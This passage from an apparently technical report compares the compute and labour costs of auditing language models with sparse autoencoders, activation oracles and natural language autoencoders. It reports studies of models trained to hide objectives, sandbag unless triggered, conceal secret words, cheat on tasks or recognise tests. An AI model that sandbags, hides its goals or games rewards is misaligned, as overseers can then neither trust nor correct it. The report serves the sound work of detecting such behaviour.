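The summaries could cost about as much as the reinforcement learning. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 500,000 of them, one for each of five positions in each of 100,000 documents. Suppose each request used 800 input tokens, including the instructions, and 100 output tokens, at assumed prices of $3 and $15 per million. The summaries would then cost 500,000 × (800 × $3 + 100 × $15) ÷ 1 million = $1,950, compared with 576 × $3 = $1,728 for the H100s. But the summaries depend on the text, not on the target's activations, so a developer can reuse them for another layer or model.

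Fine-tuning for the warm start takes less compute. At 300 tokens per example, 500,000 examples come to 150 million tokens. Training a 27B verbalizer on them would take 6 × 27 billion × 150 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 17 H100-hours at the speed assumed for the SAEs. The reconstructor would take less because it has fewer layers.

### What each further gain in FVE costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Each doubling of the steps therefore adds about the same amount:

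gain per doubling = total gain ÷ log₂(number of steps)

They don't give the number of steps for Gemma. With 1,000 steps, the gain in FVE would be 0.33 ÷ 9.97 = 0.033 per doubling of steps. The result changes little with other step counts (0.037 with 500 steps, 0.027 with 5,000). The table applies the 0.033 figure to the 576 H100-hours, assuming that every step takes the same time. The last column divides the extra hours since the row above by the extra FVE.

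| Total H100-hours | FVE | H100-hours per additional 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.60 (estimate) | 3 |
| 144 | 0.64 (estimate) | 20 |
| 288 | 0.68 (estimate) | 43 |
| 576 | 0.71 (reported) | 87 |
| 1,152 | 0.74 (estimate) | 174 |
| 2,304 | 0.78 (estimate) | 348 |

By this estimate, the first tenth of the compute produced two-thirds of the improvement. The rows beyond 576 hours are less certain, because the trend can't continue indefinitely. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, describes an independent NLA for another 27B model. Its FVE was 0.53 at the start of reinforcement learning and levelled off at around 0.78 after 800 steps.

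However, FVE values from different projects may not be comparable. The model page *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* warns that a different definition of the baseline would raise its score by about 10 percentage points. That is more than the table's estimated gain from quadrupling the compute.

A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a more useful tool. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 steps, averaged across 12 training runs. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word and at naming a concept the researchers had added to the activations, but they got no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They got worse on two tests, one about the historical period of a book and one about the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving.

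They attribute the decline to the limited space in a description, where details that help rebuild an activation can crowd out details an auditor wants. If Gemma behaved the same way, stopping after a fifth of the steps would take about 115 H100-hours and give up little. But stopping early would make little sense for a developer who cares about secret words, because those results were still improving late in training.

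### Covering more than one layer

A standard NLA covers a single layer, and in the audit only the NLA near the model's midpoint revealed the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that layer because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. Explanations from NLAs for later layers often mentioned the model's individual biases, but not that these were known errors in reward models, so an auditor using only those NLAs would have found the biases without learning the objective behind them.

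An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't know in advance which layer to examine. Training separate NLAs at three depths of Gemma 3 27B would take about 3 × 576 = 1,728 H100-hours. Training one at each of the 62 layers would take about 35,700, compared with the earlier estimate of 6,100 hours for one SAE at every layer.

Bazzani and Mossing found a way to widen coverage that takes less compute. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. The resulting NLA was better than the standard version at reporting concepts added at an early layer and at naming six secret words that were easier to read from early layers. On the other tests it did about as well or better. Training took the same number of steps, and the 27 extra placeholders in a prompt should add little compute.

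But the reward still depends only on layer 24. If something at layer 10 doesn't help rebuild layer 24, the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning it. Having the reconstructor rebuild five layers brought no clear benefit.

Oracles cover several layers from the start. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs also classified text well from activations a third and two-thirds of the way through the model, depths that were absent from training, but did much worse at the first layer and a tenth of the way through. On secret-keeping models, activations from the middle worked better than activations from three-quarters of the way through. An auditor with an oracle therefore still has to consider which depth to use, but doesn't need another training run to change it.

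### Reusing a decoder on fine-tuned models

Training compute matters much less if one decoder works on many versions of a model. *AuditBench* has 56 target models. Training an oracle for each would take 56 × 90 = 5,040 H200-hours, while training one for the original Llama 3.3 70B and reusing it would take 90.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four public NLAs. For each original model, the study used 20 Taboo models, which are versions fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. It measured how much FVE changed between the original and fine-tuned versions on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret word.

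They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual variation between neutral prompts.

| Original model | Shift on secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
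| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Reuse worked well for three of the four. FVE fell sharply on Llama but remained comparable to that of the original Qwen model, because the Llama NLA had started from a higher level. But the Qwen2.5 NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

An auditor who has the original model can measure the shift with little compute by running both versions on the same prompts. The size of the shift is an imperfect guide to the damage, since Gemma 3 27B had a considerable shift and lost little. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Activations moved three to five times as far on secret-word prompts as on neutral ones, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model will mostly test neutral prompts. For Llama, measuring the shift on neutral prompts would have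 missed most of the damage.

Verbalizers can still produce useful descriptions of a fine-tuned model without being retrained. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to 12 Taboo models and found the secret word in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. According to the paper, training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

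Further training of an existing NLA is an intermediate option. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training two NLAs on the differences between original and fine-tuned activations, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On Taboo models held out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for the Gemma 3 12B NLA. They used only the two smallest models because of the compute required. The bonus also requires knowing what kind of secret to look for, which is realistic for a benchmark but much less so for an audit.

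Training a decoder on the suspect model itself may also cause problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used the same oracle recipe but took the training activations from Taboo models instead of the original Qwen3-8B, and reports blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, suggest that starting their auditing NLA from the suspect model helped, because the NLA inherited knowledge from the suspect's weights that its training text lacked. Reusing a decoder trained on the original model is the sensible default for a lightly fine-tuned target, but either approach can fail.

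### Cheaper ways to train a decoder

An auditor who wants answers to specific questions can skip most of the NLA pipeline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 into oracles by fine-tuning them on questions and answers. They compared these with oracles first trained on PastLens, a simple task in which the model receives an activation and reproduces up to 50 of the tokens before it. PastLens needs no summaries, reconstructor or reinforcement learning.

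The PastLens oracles were often as good and took less compute. It is doubtful that the verbalizers' reinforcement learning helped here, since a verbalizer taken right after the warm start sometimes made a better oracle than one trained further. More PastLens training didn't always help either. After 2 million and 3 million sequences, the models' outputs on one test were attempts at the preceding text instead of answers to the question. These results are somewhat noisy, because rewording a question could move a score by 10% in either direction.

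The same paper mentions a closely related method, the cycle-consistent activation oracle, which another researcher developed independently. Like the NLA, it pairs a model that describes activations with one that rebuilds them. The version for Qwen3-8B used low-rank adapters for both models. Its warm start used about 50,000 examples of question answering and text prediction, which avoids the cost of summaries. Its descriptions usually had the right topic, but simple classifiers trained directly on the activations did better on all six classification tasks.

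Decoders can also reduce the cost of labelling SAEs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain SAE features from their internal representations. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, took about two hours to train on four A100s, or about 8 A100-hours.

### Training costs side by side

The table shows each training cost divided by the number of layers that supplied training activations. The SAE figures are the earlier estimates for dictionaries of 262,144 features.

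| Tool and target | Basis | Total GPU-hours | Layers | GPU-hours per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Gemma 3 27B, 8 billion tokens | Estimate | 244 (H100) | 1 | 244 |
| SAEs, Gemma 3 27B, 8 billion tokens, shared forward pass | Estimate | 6,100 (H100) | 62 | 98 |
| SAE, Gemma 3 27B, 50 million tokens | Estimate | 1.5 (H100) | 1 | 1.5 |
| AO, Qwen3-8B | Reported | 10 (H100) | 3 | 3.3 |
| AO, Gemma 2 9B | Reported | 12 (H100) | 3 | 4 |
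| AO, Gemma 3 27B | Estimate | 35 (H100) | 3 | 12 |
| AO, Llama 3.3 70B | Reported | 90 (H200) | 3 | 30 |
| NLA, Gemma 3 27B | Reported | 576 (H100) | 1 | 576 |

The SAE estimates are probably too low relative to the reported times. Similar arithmetic for the Qwen3-8B oracle gives 6 × 8 billion × 65 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 2.2 H100-hours, but the actual run took 10. If an SAE run exceeded its estimate by the same factor, one layer would take about 1,100 H100-hours and cost more than the NLA.

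Dividing an oracle's cost by three also favors the oracle, because training one for only the middle layer might still take most of the 1 million examples. The division is more meaningful for SAEs, since each layer gets its own dictionary.

Cost also depends on how long one chooses to train. The SAE trained on 50 million tokens has the lowest training cost in the table, but it may well lack the rare concepts that matter in an audit. Stopping an NLA's training early would also save most of its cost, though the drawbacks would be different.

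Finally, GPU-hours don't include the cost of text written by other models. One SAE layer would cost about $2,330, with $730 for GPU time and $1,600 for labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2024 prices. The NLA would cost about $3,680, with $1,728 for GPU time and $1,950 for the summaries estimated above. That makes the NLA 1.6 times as expensive as the SAE, compared with 2.4 times on GPU time alone. Labels from GPT-4o mini would lower the SAE's total to about $800, and a cheaper model could presumably write the NLA's summaries as well.

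## What does it cost to run each tool on a transcript?

For a 10,000-token transcript, an SAE takes less than a second of GPU time, and an activation oracle takes seconds to minutes, depending on how many questions the auditor asks. An NLA that describes every token takes about 40 minutes. Even the NLA costs only a few dollars for one transcript from a mid-sized open model. The difference between the tools matters when an auditor has thousands of transcripts or wants to monitor a whole training run.

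### Work per token

A forward pass through Gemma 3 27B, the model in the earlier worked example, takes about 2 × 27 billion = 54 billion operations per token. All three tools need this pass because it produces the activations.

An SAE only has to run its encoder to find the active features. This is one matrix multiplication, which takes 2dn = 2 × 5,376 × 262,144 = 2.8 billion operations and adds about 5% to Gemma's own computation. The labels already exist, so turning features into text only requires a lookup.

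An oracle is as large as the target model, and it has to process a prompt and write an answer. With a 25-token prompt and a 20-token answer, one question about one activation takes about 2.4 trillion operations (45 tokens × 54 billion operations per token).

An NLA generates much more text, about 500 tokens per activation according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. For a verbalizer of Gemma's size, that takes 500 × 54 billion = 27 trillion operations, so describing a single token takes about as much arithmetic as running the SAE over the entire transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the public NLAs, including the one for Gemma 3 27B, generate 130 tokens on average.

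### A 10,000-token transcript

The estimates below use the earlier speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the SAE. Generating text is less efficient, so the decoder estimates assume that one H100 produces 2,000 output tokens per second when generating many descriptions at once. The price is again $3 per H100-hour. The times exclude Gemma's pass over the transcript (about 1.4 seconds) and the processing of the decoders' prompts.

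| Method | Output | H100 time | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at one layer, top 15 features per token | 150,000 labels | 0.07 seconds | under $0.01 |
| SAEs at all 62 layers, top 15 features per token | 9.3 million labels | 4 seconds | under $0.01 |
| AO, one question per block of 50 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 2 seconds | under $0.01 |
| AO, one question at every token | 200,000 tokens | 100 seconds | $0.08 |
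| AO, five answers at every token | 1 million tokens | 8 minutes | $0.42 |
| NLA, 50 sampled positions, 500 tokens each | 25,000 tokens | 13 seconds | $0.01 |
| NLA, every token, 130 tokens each | 1.3 million tokens | 11 minutes | $0.54 |
| NLA, every token, 500 tokens each | 5 million tokens | 42 minutes | $2.08 |

The compute an oracle needs depends on how many questions the auditor asks. If each answer is 20 tokens long, asking 25 questions at every token of the transcript would produce as much text as the longer NLA descriptions. An auditor with one specific suspicion should need much less compute with an oracle than with an NLA, but one who has no idea what to ask could easily ask enough questions to erase the difference.

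Asking about blocks of tokens takes even less compute, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on runs of up to 50 activations as well as single ones. They got the best results on two of their three secret-keeping tasks by giving the oracle every activation in the prompt, but a single activation at the start of the assistant's turn worked better for the Taboo models. Longer blocks also make text inversion easier, so the team favoured single activations when training on classification questions.

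The SAE's output is cheap to produce but long. At about 10 tokens per label, 150,000 labels come to 1.5 million tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the top 50 features at each token instead of 15, which would give 500,000 labels, or 5 million tokens. The longest NLA run also produced 5 million tokens. At $1 per million input tokens, a language model would cost $5 to read either output, more than twice the GPU cost of that NLA run. With either tool, processing the output can cost more than generating it, even before counting human time.

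Many labels are also useless for an audit. Anthropic notes that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Its researchers have experimented with turn-averaged SAEs, which average the activations in each turn of a conversation and return one set of features per turn. If the example transcript had 20 turns, 15 labels per turn would give 300 labels instead of 150,000.

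### Why NLAs don't scale to long transcripts or training runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Their targets are Claude models, and a verbalizer is as large as its target, so the limit is less cautious than it looks from the $2 in the table. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, a plausible price for a large commercial model, the 5 million tokens needed to describe a 10,000-token transcript would cost $125. A 100,000-token transcript would cost $1,250, and long transcripts are common in audits of production models.

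Compute also grows with the number of transcripts. Describing every token in 1,000 such transcripts from Gemma would take 694 H100-hours, more than the 576 hours of reinforcement learning that produced the NLA. Describing only 50 sampled positions in each would take 3.5 H100-hours.

Monitoring a training run would be far more expensive. Suppose a model of Gemma's size generates 100 billion tokens during reinforcement learning:

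- running an SAE at one layer would take 100 billion × 2.8 billion ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 700,000 seconds, or about 200 H100-hours ($600);
- describing every token with an NLA would take 100 billion × 500 ÷ 2,000 = 25 billion seconds, or about 7 million H100-hours ($21 million).

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs or linear probes might scale to whole training runs where NLAs can't. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from an activation, and takes only about 11,000 operations per token here. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also calls NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

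Nobody could read the 1.5 trillion labels the SAE would return for such a run, so software would have to count features or raise an alert when particular ones became active. There is some evidence that such scanning works. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to compare collections of text, and found larger differences than language models did, at a half to an eighth of the cost. In one comparison, the features showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. But the study compared SAEs with models that read text, so it doesn't show how SAEs would compare with activation decoders.

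### What random sampling misses

Most auditors who use an NLA on long transcripts will have to sample. If a share s of the positions would reveal the problem and the auditor picks k at random, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − s)ᵏ

If a remark takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, s is 1%. A random sample of 50 positions would miss the remark about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 300 positions, or 150,000 tokens of descriptions.

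This may explain part of the shortfall in the blackmail test, where sampling 50 random positions per response missed suspicions that Claude had openly written down. More samples might not have fixed this, though, because the formula assumes that any position within the remark would reveal the suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. A language model reading the transcript itself would have caught the remark using a few thousand input tokens.

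Reading more positions also produces more false alarms. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete, and used an NLA to look for signs that the model knew it had invented an answer. On transcripts without any invention, their grader flagged about 1% of descriptions. If such errors were independent, 50 descriptions would produce at least one false alarm in 39% of honest transcripts, and describing all 10,000 tokens would produce about 100 false alarms per transcript. The rate depends heavily on the grader and the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions suggested that the model was aware of a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

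### Choosing positions and averaging over them

Spacing the positions evenly doesn't solve the problem. In *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) had a model judge whether a coding agent had cheated on its task. They applied an NLA to the judging model's activations at eight evenly spaced positions. Most descriptions covered only the local format, such as command-line output, and on one task they were nearly identical for a run that cheated and one that didn't. Choosing the tokens the model attended to most worked no better.

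Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the judging model whether the agent had cheated, then described the activation at its answer. On two datasets, this worked better than describing activations at evenly spaced positions, and on a third it worked about as well. It also required describing fewer positions. But the auditor must already know what to ask. The researchers also point out that a follow-up question lets a model draw conclusions from the full transcript that it had not drawn when it wrote the response.

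*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested position choice much more thoroughly. The study generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token of every transcript, and used a language model to judge whether each was about the threat under audit. It then compared ways of choosing positions in advance. The best was usually a simple statistical model that can choose positions without running the target, because it uses only the structure of the chat: who is speaking, how far into the message the token is, and whether it belongs to the formatting between messages.

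An audit counted as successful if at least one chosen description was about the threat. On a set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), describing only 5% of positions, selected by chat structure, kept 99.5% of the successes found by describing every token. Selecting 5% at random kept 76%. On the Taboo models, selection by chat structure kept 96%, compared with 59% for random selection. On a second set of attacks, both methods kept all the successes because most positions were relevant.

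Requiring three relevant descriptions reduced the first two figures for chat structure to 79% and 57%. The stricter requirement matters because NLA claims are more trustworthy when they recur across tokens. On Liars' Bench, a set of honest and dishonest transcripts, the method kept 81% even when only one description was required.

In the 10,000-token example, 5% would be 500 positions, or 250,000 tokens of descriptions at a GPU cost of about $0.10. But the study's transcripts were short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, and the threat was in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset. The statistical model was also trained on examples with the relevant positions labelled. An auditor looking for an unknown problem in a long agent transcript has no such labels, so the savings could be much smaller.

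Another way to cut the number of descriptions is to average the activations before describing them. Bazzani and Mossing scaled each activation to length 1 and averaged over windows of 4 to 256 tokens:

h̄ = (1/w) × (sum of h / ‖h‖ over the w tokens in the window)

With windows of 64 tokens, the example transcript needs 157 descriptions. Each is limited to 150 tokens, so describing the whole transcript takes at most 23,550 tokens, slightly fewer than 50 long descriptions of single positions take.

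Averaging works better for signals spread across many tokens than for brief ones. Signs of an invented answer appeared throughout the invented passage, so wider windows made them easier to find until the window became longer than the passage. Signs of a Taboo model's secret word appeared mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so every increase in width diluted them. An NLA trained partly on averaged activations did better than the standard version on the secret words with wide windows, and about as well on most single-token tests. Turn-averaged SAEs may well have the same trouble with signals confined to a few tokens.

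### Scanning first and describing second

The obvious way to combine the tools is to run an SAE over the whole transcript and use a decoder only where the features look suspicious. If the SAE scan selected 2% of the example transcript, the NLA would write 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens for about $0.04 of GPU time, compared with $2.08 to decode the whole transcript.

But an SAE can't flag a concept for which it has no feature, and a decoder would be most useful in those cases. As a safeguard, an auditor could also run the decoder on some random positions or averaged windows. A linear probe could do the scanning instead. Bowkis and Africa found that a probe detected cheating better overall than NLA descriptions did, but a probe needs training for each model and each kind of problem.

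Nobody appears to have measured a pipeline in which an SAE chooses the positions for a decoder. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* comes closest, but it used 13 low-compute signals from the target's predictions, attention and raw activations rather than SAE features. Its results are a reason not to assume that a scan will help. Choosing positions by chat structure beat the best individual signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Some signals also had to be used in opposite directions for different threats, and using one in the wrong direction was worse than choosing at random.

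A first test would need little new computation. The study's descriptions and judgements are public and cover Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and McDougall and colleagues have released SAEs for every layer of both models. A researcher could run those SAEs on the same transcripts and check whether their features identify the relevant positions better than chat structure does.

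## How many human hours go into browsing features and reading descriptions?

At the low end of the hours auditors have reported, one researcher with an SAE took 90 minutes to find a decisive lead in one model. At the high end, a team with neither an SAE nor a decoder had a limit of 240 person-hours for five models. At an assumed $100 per hour, these come to $150 and $24,000. By the earlier estimates, an SAE for one layer of Gemma 3 27B costs about $2,330 with labels, and an NLA about $3,680. Labour can therefore be a small part of an audit's cost or nearly all of it.

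### The hidden-objective game

The 90-minute figure comes from a blind auditing game in which Marks and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku they had trained to exploit fictional errors in reward models. One of these errors, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The 52 resulting behaviours are linked only by the model having learned that reward models score them highly, so an auditor who has listed them still has to find the reason for them. The model would readily have disclosed that reason if the researchers hadn't trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

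Four teams received the model without being told how it had been made, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After an open investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams then had to explain the cause of that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Of the four teams, only the three with training data succeeded. The teams' methods included chatting with the model, asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), writing the start of its replies to trick it into revealing secrets, and browsing SAE features. The breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward models. After that, a team could read the full list of errors in the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

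One researcher on the best-performing team found those documents, the decisive lead, after 90 minutes. That excludes the time spent writing the report, training the SAE and building an interface to browse it. Anthropic's summary of the game gives no team sizes, time limit or times for the other teams, so we can't use it to put an upper bound on the total hours.

Since a plain search of the training data worked equally well, the SAE may not have saved this researcher much time. It had a clearer advantage when the investigation started from a strange behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for the recipe only finds more recipes. Marks and colleagues found that the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. By switching these features on and off, they confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.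 They don't say how long this took. They also advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gives fuller labour figures. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and prepared three harmless models as decoys. Two decoys had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look larger. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

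| Stage | Limit in person-hours | Main methods | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, five simpler models | 40 | Reading transcripts, prompting | 4 of 5 |
| Final game, phase one | 160 | The same, plus linear probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, phase two, same models | 80 | Fine-tuning the models on correct answers | 2 of 5 |

For four people, 160 person-hours is a full working week each. The limits exclude preparation, and the team developed most of its methods before the games began, so the total labour may have been considerably higher.

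The trial took 10 person-hours per correct judgement (40 ÷ 4), and the final game took up to 120, or (160 + 80) ÷ 2. There, the team caught one sandbagger, missed the other, cleared one harmless model and wrongly flagged two others. The figure of 120 means little, because random guessing would get 2.5 of the five models right on average.

More time would probably have helped the team, which ran out before it could fine-tune any model on the tool-use tasks or fine-tune the padded Llama model at all. When Taylor and colleagues did this fine-tuning after the game, the sandbagger the team had missed improved by 35 percentage points on the one task where it was underperforming. They believe this result would have persuaded the team that the model was sandbagging.

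In phase one, the team's probes pointed to deception in the sandbagger that the team judged safe, but the team didn't trust this evidence because it couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting. Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at the tokens with high probe scores could have given the team more confidence. A team using SAE features or decoder outputs would have to do similar work before relying on them.

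The team did not try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Reusing public SAEs would also have been difficult, since the rules forbade the team from working out which original models the targets came from. A developer auditing its own model wouldn't face that restriction.

After the game, the researchers applied public SAEs from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to the two sandbaggers. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But when they ran the original Llama model on the same tests, its most active feature was about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, though the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor could have spent hours on that false lead.

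Another feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in one sandbagger during tests than in ordinary chat. It wasn't among the most active features, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed it. Taylor and colleagues are still divided on whether SAEs would have helped the team.

### How many features people inspect

Ranking the features can make browsing much easier. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer. For each of several datasets, they ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen between an early version of the model and the final one.

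The card lists the top ten features for six datasets. These 60 entries have about 44 different labels. A language model wrote most of them, and people rewrote five. The researchers also picked out six other features for steering experiments and three whose activation had fallen. In total, people relabelled or singled out 14 features from a dictionary of more than a million (one of the features is number 1,016,802).

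The browsing showed that features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on several tests of misconduct, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

The researchers must have inspected more than 14 features, because Anthropic doesn't count the ones they looked at and dismissed. It also doesn't report the time per feature. To interpret a feature, the researchers read examples of text that activated it and looked at the words it made more likely. If this took five minutes per feature, 14 features would take 70 minutes and 44 would take 3 hours and 40 minutes.

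Working out how features influence one another takes much longer than browsing them and reading their descriptions. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about Anthropic's research, estimated that this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. An auditor can't do that for every suspicious reply.

### Labour behind the graders and filters

Audits that look automatic also depend on human work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to find descriptions that mentioned a test. To check the model's judgments, two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand, and they agreed with the model 97% of the time. At 500 tokens per description, 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute, the reading alone would take 186 × 375 ÷ 240 = 291 minutes, or nearly five hours, and twice that if both people read every description.

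The grader was hard to design because many descriptions only resemble a reference to a test. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as recognising a test, since GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, but a description that mentioned the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not.

Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by auditing agents. They had started with a grader from an earlier study, but it gave too little credit to reports that relied on the target's activations instead of its training data. They added a clause to the grader's instructions, adjusted the instructions until its grades matched their own judgements, and then kept the same instructions for all runs. Assuming 15 minutes per report, reading all 22 once would take 5.5 hours.

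Building and checking a grader is mostly one-time work, since a finished grader can process thousands of descriptions. But an auditor with a new question may need to build and check another.

The filters for the SAE and AO tools in *AuditBench* also took work. Full audits would have been too expensive for testing every design, so Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 target models and built two quicker tests. In one, a language model guessed the planted behaviour from the tool's output alone. In the other, a language model judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for the behaviour. They used the results to choose settings such as how closely related the features at a token had to be for the agent to see them.

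The benchmark paper doesn't report how many hours this preparation took. If two people had spent two weeks on it, or 160 hours in total, that would be about 2.9 hours for each of the benchmark's 56 targets. An auditor with a single target would spend all 160 hours on that target. Tools that only prompt the model needed similar preparation to work well, so the need for it isn't specific to SAEs and decoders.

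### Whether prose saves time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are convenient because an auditor can read the descriptions directly. With an SAE, the auditor often has to look through examples to understand what a feature means. A description can also be more specific than a label from a fixed dictionary.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then gone back to it. The researchers supported this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence a particular output. They suggest using NLAs as a convenient way to form a hypothesis, then checking it with methods that may need more resources.

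The time this saves depends on how much text the auditor reads. The table gives estimated reading times for the earlier 10,000-token transcript, again assuming 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute.

| Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 turn-averaged SAE labels | 2,250 | 9 minutes |
| AO answers, one per block of 50 tokens | 3,000 | 13 minutes |
| NLA descriptions at 50 positions, 130 tokens each | 4,875 | 20 minutes |
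| The transcript itself | 7,500 | 31 minutes |
| NLA descriptions at 50 positions, 500 tokens each | 18,750 | 78 minutes |
| SAE labels, top 15 at every token | 1.1 million | 78 hours |
| NLA descriptions at every token, 500 tokens each | 3.75 million | 260 hours |

Fifty long descriptions take more than twice as long to read as the transcript. At $100 per hour, reading them would cost $130, compared with about one cent of GPU time to generate them.

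The turn-averaged SAE labels are the quickest to read, but the auditor also has to examine any features that look interesting. If each feature takes three minutes, examining 23 would bring the total to 9 + 23 × 3 = 78 minutes, the same as for the 50 long descriptions. An auditor who expects to examine only a few features would save time with the SAE.

Auditors also need to check the descriptions, because many of their specific claims are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for a couplet about a man and a carrot, the NLA's output mentioned an earlier line about a short, sweet verse, but the prompt contained no such line. An auditor can check a claim like this by reading the prompt, but can't use a transcript to settle what the model was planning. Checking each description for one minute would raise the total for 50 long descriptions from 78 minutes to 128.

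Writing quality also declined steadily during NLA training. In informal experiments, the researchers stopped taking the logarithm of the reconstruction error in the reward. Training became slower and scores on one group of tests fell slightly, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. A developer could therefore spend more on training to make the output easier to read. If reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B took 50% longer, the extra 288 H100-hours would cost $864 at $3 each, and the change would pay for itself once it saved auditors about nine hours.

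An auditor can also have a language model search or summarise either kind of output. This removes most of the reading. It also removes much of NLAs' advantage, because a language model can go through feature examples as well as prose. The auditor would still have to check the claims in the summary.

### A timed comparison

The claim that prose saves time is plausible but untested. None of these studies timed people using an SAE against people using a decoder, and none reports minutes per feature or per description.

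A study could compare SAEs and activation decoders without training any new models. The 56 main targets in *AuditBench* are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for which SAEs, an activation oracle and an NLA already exist. Each participant would audit three targets with different planted behaviours: one with chat alone, one with chat and an SAE, and one with chat and a decoder. The three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so 18 participants would allow three people per order. The organisers would also vary which target goes with which tool, so that an easy target doesn't make one tool look better.

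To have an 80% chance of detecting a tool that halves the time to a confirmed finding, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln 2)²

participants. Here s is the standard deviation, across participants, of the difference between their log times with the two tools. If s is 1, n is about 16, so 18 people would be enough. The value of s is a guess, and a small pilot should replace it. With a limit of four hours per audit, the study would take at most 18 × 3 × 4 = 216 person-hours, slightly less than the final sandbagging game. Audits that reach the limit without a finding would provide less information, so the study might need more people.

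The software should record when a participant first states the correct hypothesis, when that hypothesis passes an independent check, and how much time the participant spends on each feature or description and on false leads. The organisers should report preparation and training time separately, because leaving them out would favour whichever tool takes longer to set up or learn. Some sessions should use a model with no planted behaviour, to measure how much time participants waste with each tool when there is nothing to find.

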